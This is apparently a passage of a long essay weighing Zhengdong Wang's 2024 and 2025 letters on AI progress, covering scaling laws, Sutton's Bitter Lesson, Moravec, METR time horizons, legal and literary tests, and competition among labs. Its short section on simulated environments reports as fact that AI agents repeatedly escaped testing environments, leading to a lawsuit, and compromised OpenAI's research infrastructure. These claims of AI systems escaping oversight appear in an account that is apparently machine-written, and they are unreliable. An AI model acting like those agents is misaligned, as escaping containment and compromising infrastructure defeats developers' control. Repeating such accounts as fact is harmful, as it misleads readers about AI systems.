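Wang's two conclusions imply different results for this test. He had said that models would fall short at making breakthroughs because nobody can state the process that led Kaplan and colleagues to scaling laws. But Owen and Bye didn't have to describe any process, only to measure whether the new method worked, and Wang's first conclusion implies that models will pass a test of that kind. The mathematical proofs raise the same difficulty, since nobody can state how a mathematician has the idea for a proof either. Being able to recognise a result seems to matter more than being able to state how to reach it. The choice of question is the only part of Wang's example that still supports his view of breakthroughs. Nobody had set Kaplan and colleagues the task of finding a scaling law, whereas Sol and Fable started with a defined goal.

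### Places for agents to practise

Wang expected demand for automated actions to fund simulated environments where agents could be tested safely. Labs now train and test agents in such environments on a large scale, but he was wrong about safety, which he mentioned only in passing, because agents have sometimes escaped. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that hosted some of its training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

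### Social science, literature and law

In social science, Wang predicted that models would "surely" pass the most ambitious tests then available. One of his examples was simulating how particular people answer surveys. This was a safe prediction, since he noted that models already did this almost as well as the people could repeat their own answers. It is harder to agree on whether a model has passed the tests of geopolitical theories because, as PresidentBench illustrates, somebody has to decide which answer about Taiwan is correct.

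Wang forecast that AI would fall short of classic literature while doing very well at each step that goes into writing it. A 2025 blind comparison by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon fits the second half of that forecast. Expert readers compared short passages that trained writers and AI had written in the styles of well-known authors. They strongly preferred the human passages when the models had received only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passages when the researchers had fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works. Imitating an author for a few hundred words is a task that people can specify, and the author's books supply the data.

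None of this is a classic, but nothing could have become one by now. Even a novel that an AI published the day after Wang's letter would have had less than two years to find readers who might call it a classic, so the forecast being right so far is very weak evidence for it. Mollick already credits Fable 5.2 with creativity, judgement and playfulness for a short video with a twist ending that it made from a single request.

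Wang expected that Amodei would never see AI make the law more impartial, because people don't trust each other's definitions of justice. The following month, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran published *Judge AI* (2025), an experiment that makes the difficulty clearer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to American federal judges, and varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The model was swayed by precedent but not by sympathy, while the opposite was true of the judges.

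The model applied the law more mechanically than the judges did, as Amodei wanted. People who believe courts should treat likeable and unlikeable people alike will call that an improvement, but people who want judges to leave room for mercy will not, and a larger sample of cases wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Even without such agreement, Wang would be wrong about Amodei's hope if a country let AI decide small claims and both winners and losers came to trust it more than the old courts.

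### How could the thesis fail?

Anyone who wants to defend Wang against a failed forecast can say that nobody had stated a goal properly, or that the period he meant by "soon" hasn't ended yet.

Wang's forecast gives no date, but it can still lose credibility gradually. Suppose "very soon" means an even chance of success within two years, and an even chance again in each later two-year period. The probability that a goal is still out of reach after t years is then 2^(−t/2), which is a half after two years and an eighth after six. If robots still can't do ordinary housework at the end of 2030, the forecast will look poor on this reading.

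The excuse about badly stated goals is more troublesome, partly because researchers tend to start by fixing the faults they can describe. The faults that remain will therefore tend to be hard to describe at every stage of progress, whether AI is about to stop improving or about to overtake everybody. For that reason, Wang gets little support from Mollick's observation that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, even though this makes them harder to describe. A result can test the excuse only if people agree beforehand that the goal is well stated.

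Some of Wang's forecasts pass that test. An open theorem is precisely stated, and the forecast about theorems could have failed. RE-Bench was a named test with published human scores, so a long plateau below the experts would have counted against Wang. In the legal forecast, Wang names a witness, which gives it a deadline of sorts, and one widely accepted success would refute it. The forecasts about biology, robots, classic writing and "42" do much worse on the test, and it is hard to imagine so little confusion that the one about research would fail.

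The test that Owen and Bye ran is a good candidate for future work. It has a numerical score, a human result to match and an obvious use, although each attempt costs thousands of dollars, so it isn't fast in the sense that Wang meant. If strong teams with plenty of compute work on such tests for several years and models still achieve only a small fraction of what human researchers do, his first conclusion will be in doubt. His second would be weakened if models began to choose questions as fruitful as the one Kaplan and colleagues chose, before anyone had worked out how to describe a fruitful question. OpenAI's researchers already give Codex part of the credit for the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so this could happen well before an AI has had time to write a classic.

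## The 2025 letter: growing compute as the cause of AI progress

In the *2024 letter*, Wang explained AI progress by the tests that researchers choose. In the letter he posted on 30 December 2025, he attributed the rising scores to compute. Jackson Dahl, who invited Wang onto Dialectic after reading it, sums up Wang's case as the view that it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue.

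In 2023 Wang and Ramani wanted strong evidence before they would expect AI to break with the history of economic growth. By 2025 Wang was looking at the history of computing instead, where a slowdown would be the break, so the burden of proof now fell on people who expected a slowdown.

### Five years of surprises

Dahl writes that Wang took a long time to become "AGI-pilled" and had spent years feeling late to the field. *2025 Letter*, an online summary of the letter, gives examples, including a school science fair, an undergraduate machine learning course and the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Each time, later advances dwarfed the ones he thought he had missed. The summary contains mistakes (it dates a well-known 2019 essay to the 1970s), so its outline of these stories is more reliable than its details.

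Steady exponential growth would produce both impressions. If a quantity quadruples every year, three quarters of its present size appeared in the past twelve months, so a newcomer always seems to have just missed most of the growth. But the coming year will add four times as much as the last.

According to the same summary, Wang gave an agent in a simulated world at DeepMind about 1,000 times more compute. The agent moved so smoothly that he suspected a bug, because he couldn't have controlled it that well himself. At the growth rate given in the summary, four to five times a year, the compute used to train leading models takes between four and five years to increase a thousandfold, but Wang saw the effect of such an increase within a single project. One agent in one simulated world is weak evidence about AI in general, though seeing the result understandably moved him more than a chart would.

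Samuel Albanie tells a similar story in *Reflections on 2025*. Albanie, who now works on AI evaluations, was at Oxford in early 2021, designing specialised computer vision systems, when a simple system with far more pre-training compute beat his approach. He spent the afternoon walking around a park in shock. He thinks hearing about scale doesn't convince engineers, and that they have to see it work in a field they know too well to be easily impressed.

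Wang gives doubters much the same advice. They should pick a problem they know thoroughly, predict how a model will do, and watch it prove them wrong. Knowing the problem helps them spot answers that only look right, and writing down the prediction stops them from deciding afterwards that they expected the result. The method is good for correcting one person's expectations but is weaker evidence for everyone else, because researchers whose private tests no model passed in five years would have had little reason to write a letter about it.

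### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in 2019. According to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, Sutton thought researchers repeatedly expect the next advance to come from building human expertise into a program, only to be beaten by a more general method that makes good use of extra computation. For example, chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves on specialised hardware beat programs full of chess knowledge. Sutton suggested that researchers resist the lesson because building in what they know is satisfying.

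Whether expert rules or a general program works better can depend on when they are compared. Suppose, for example, that a program with expert rules performs as well today as a general program would with 20 times today's compute, but doesn't improve with more. A researcher comparing the two today would correctly choose the expert rules. But if available compute grows fourfold a year, the general program will catch up in a little over two years and then pull ahead.

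Sutton's argument leaves plenty of room for ideas, since search and learning are ideas too. He favoured the ones that keep improving as compute grows.

Wang told Dialectic that even genius may be a very large search. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Move 37, that looked like a flash of intuition. Wang suspects it would look obvious to anyone who had examined all the millions of alternatives, and he expects the same of knowledge work and eventually of invention. However, no machine can examine every position in Go. AlphaGo used trained networks to choose which moves to examine, and every finished game had a clear winner. Invention has no final score, so a larger search helps only if there is a way to recognise a good result.

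The idea that compute drives AI is much older than Sutton's essay. Albanie traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the human optic nerve performs about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second. He put this at over a million times what the computers then available to Stanford's AI researchers could do. Moravec thought his colleagues were neglecting this gap, and wrote that "with enough power, anything will fly".

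His best evidence came in a second paper, in 1998, which MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* quotes at length. From about 1960 to 1990 computers became much cheaper, but a typical AI research group still worked with about one MIPS (a million instructions per second), because budgets had shrunk and more groups had to share the money. Progress was disappointing. Then the computing power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

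This is more persuasive than a chart on which compute and AI both go up, since many other things also rose over those decades. During Moravec's long freeze, the number of research groups grew but their computers barely improved. It still isn't a clean experiment, because methods and digital data also improved in the 1990s, and Moravec chose his explanation after seeing the results. But he also forecast that cheap machines in the 2020s would have the power to match the human brain. He got the decade about right for much intellectual work, though the leading models run in expensive data centres.

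Dahl calls the "compute theory of everything" Wang's own, while MBI Deep Dives says that Albanie coined the phrase. Albanie is more likely the source. He uses the phrase as a heading and as the name of a creed. In a footnote he also thanks "ZD" for criticising "the framing" in a draft, which Wang would probably not have needed to do if the framing were his own. However, the two men had often talked about the subject, and Albanie recommends Wang's writing on it.

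People outside the field also read their letters. The investor who writes MBI Deep Dives, who describes himself as an "AGI atheist" or perhaps an agnostic, named both letters among the year's best. Moravec's papers, which he found through Albanie, made him wonder whether he had weaker grounds for his disbelief than believers had for their belief. The blog post *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang* puts an extract from Zhengdong Wang's letter beside one from Dan Wang's, and recommends Dan Wang's to readers with time for only one.

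### Why a slowdown would be strange

Wang bases his case on several trends that have lasted for years. The table shows what three of them would produce if they continued for five more years. It uses the rates in the online summary and, for Moore's law, the usual doubling every two years.

| Trend | Rate | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can complete | Doubles every seven months | About 380 times |
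| Compute used to train leading models | Four to five times a year | About 1,000 to 3,100 times |
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | Doubles every two years | Nearly 6 times |

The first row refers to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon would be followed by models with horizons of about 3.3 hours after one year, 35 hours (roughly a working week) after three years, and 380 hours (more than nine working weeks) after five years.

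The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If chips improve by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, most of a fourfold annual increase in compute has to come from more chips, designs better suited to AI, or longer training runs. If all of that came from buying more chips, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $180 billion in five years. This overstates the cost, because AI chips have improved faster than their transistor counts alone would suggest, but the compute trend clearly depends on investors as well as engineers. In 2023 Ramani and Wang listed the price of hardware among their reasons for doubt.

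According to the summary, Wang replies that the trend has seemed close to its limit many times, and people have always found a way to extend it. Reasoning models are a recent example. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says labs trained them in 2025 by rewarding answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding puzzles. This training improved models so cheaply that it "gobbled up the compute" that labs had intended for pre-training.

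Such a switch can hide a limit for a while. A new kind of training that takes 1% of a lab's compute can grow a hundredfold before it fills the budget, but after that only as fast as the budget does. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated early in the year that they couldn't keep scaling up this training at the same rate for long. To continue, the overall trend then needs another new method or much more money.

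Wang also extended the trend back to before computers. He drew on Herbert Simon, who won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics and who saw firms as systems for processing information. Like computers, firms have a hierarchy and a limited capacity for reasoning. The cost of making one unit also falls predictably as a firm's total production grows, a pattern called a learning curve. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. AI scaling laws follow the same kind of curve, with compute in place of production and error in place of cost. Wang suggested that one might therefore trace the trend behind Moore's law back 400 years, to the invention of the joint-stock company.

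The comparison makes Moore's law look less like luck in one industry. But nobody has measured how much information a seventeenth-century trading company processed, so there is no 400-year curve to extend. Income per person has been measured, and Ramani and Wang used that record in 2023 to argue for caution. If people have been getting steadily better at processing information since the first joint-stock companies, economic growth has so far been slow despite that improvement.

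### The case against

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs and former Google DeepMind researcher, takes the opposite view in her essay *On the slow death of scaling*. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* introduces the essay together with her earlier paper *The Hardware Lottery*, in which she argued that the ideas that succeed in AI are often the ones that run best on the available hardware, not necessarily the best scientifically.

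That is a serious problem for the Bitter Lesson. Sutton found that the methods that had won made good use of computation. But if methods that suited the available chips also attracted the money and the researchers, they would have won more often even if some neglected approach could have achieved more with less compute. The history would look just as Sutton described it, but we could learn little from it about what happens when adding compute stops improving results.

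AI progress also comes from better techniques and data, which Epoch AI estimates make it about three times cheaper each year to develop a model of a given standard. In a well-known example from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 at what Epoch AI presumes was a fraction of the development cost. If compute grows four to five times a year and each unit becomes three times as effective, the combined gain is 12 to 15 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for scaling laws, growth in compute accounts for 56% to 59% of that gain, so on these figures it is the larger cause of progress but far from the only one.

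A defender of Wang can answer that researchers need compute to find better techniques, because they have to test many ideas and most fail. This is surely true to some extent, but this argument also makes the theory much harder to test, since any clever shortcut then counts as another success for compute. As for the hardware lottery, Wang's forecast only requires that compute-intensive methods keep working and that companies keep paying for them, not that they be the best methods possible.

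MBI Deep Dives retells a joke by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Sceptics' past mistakes are a fair reason to doubt the next sceptic, but a weaker reason to think that any particular measure will keep rising. Processor clock speeds, for example, stopped climbing steadily.

### The trends in 2026

Dahl reports that Wang thinks we will soon know whether the sceptics are right. Evidence from the first year counts against a slowdown.

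Time horizons were already ahead of the seven-month trend when Wang posted his letter. Albanie writes that the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of about five minutes in early 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.5 reached four hours and 49 minutes in late 2025. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about 40 minutes, but the horizon actually doubled in under four months on average. Albanie warns that the latest estimate is very uncertain, but even half that figure would mean a doubling time of less than four and a half months.

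Another year at the slower, seven-month rate would bring the horizon to about 16 hours. By late 2026, leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Faster progress alone would not show that compute was the cause. Suppose the prediction error of a lab's models began to fall seven times faster in percentage terms. Under a simple scaling law, growing compute could explain this only if its annual growth factor were raised to the seventh power, so fourfold annual growth would have to become more than 16,000-fold. No company could buy chips at that rate, so most of the improvement would have to come from something else, such as better training methods.

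Compute might still deserve some credit in such a case if the lab had used many AI agents to find the better methods. Comparing labs with similar amounts of compute would help show how much credit it deserves. If one lab improved several times faster than the rest, its methods would be the obvious explanation.

AI has gained abilities in roughly the order Moravec described. In 1998 he compared AI to a flood rising over a landscape, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social skills on the peaks. By the end of 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous open theorems, while its progress with physical work was much harder to judge. Moravec expected the flood to reach the peaks within half a century, by 2048.

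### Society and competition

According to the summary, Wang separates the first-order effects of AI (what the models will be able to do) from the second-order effects (how people and institutions will respond). He thinks the second-order effects are much harder to predict and that AI researchers have too large a role in discussing them. He would like to hear more from political scientists, economists, philosophers and artists.

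Wang takes his example of a failure to think things through from the investor Peter Thiel. Elon Musk predicts a billion humanoid robots within ten years, yet still worries about the American budget deficit. Thiel argues that growth on that scale would solve the deficit problem. If a government borrows 6% of national output every year, including to cover interest payments, and output grows by 4% a year in cash terms, its debt settles at about 156% of output. If output grows by 20% a year, the debt settles at 36%. Someone who expected the robots would have other concerns, such as who would own them.

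Wang is fairly relaxed about how people will spend their time. He told Dialectic that they would find more niches, write more fiction and take on new projects, and that readers and writers could decide together to value a human's work even if a machine's were better by some measure. He also doubts that surpassing people would give AI a deep understanding of reality, because human language and thought may be more predictable than people had supposed.

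Wang told Dialectic that the only change in his AGI timeline that mattered to him was coming to expect AGI in his lifetime. He compares the news to a terminal diagnosis or a lottery win, because either would make a person ask sooner what they value. He values pluralism, perhaps above everything else, so he wants strong competition among AI developers to guard against concentrated power. He says people who resent large technology companies for making the decisions should get involved.

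His theory of progress makes that difficult. If the compute behind a leading model grows four to five times a year, the number of organisations that can afford to build one will probably shrink. A lab that waits a year can use cheaper techniques to match last year's best model for about a third of the original cost, but by then the leaders have better models. Competition among a few very rich companies, or between two countries, may be the most that anyone can realistically hope for. MBI Deep Dives would settle for the second. It hopes the race between the United States and China stays uncertain forever, because it suspects both would treat the rest of the world better if neither had a decisive lead.

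More competition could also make misuse worse, because each additional lab with a powerful model is another place where a malicious person might get one. Wang has a reason to accept that risk, since he considers the loss of individual liberty the larger danger. Someone who feared an engineered pandemic more than a monopoly would want fewer labs.
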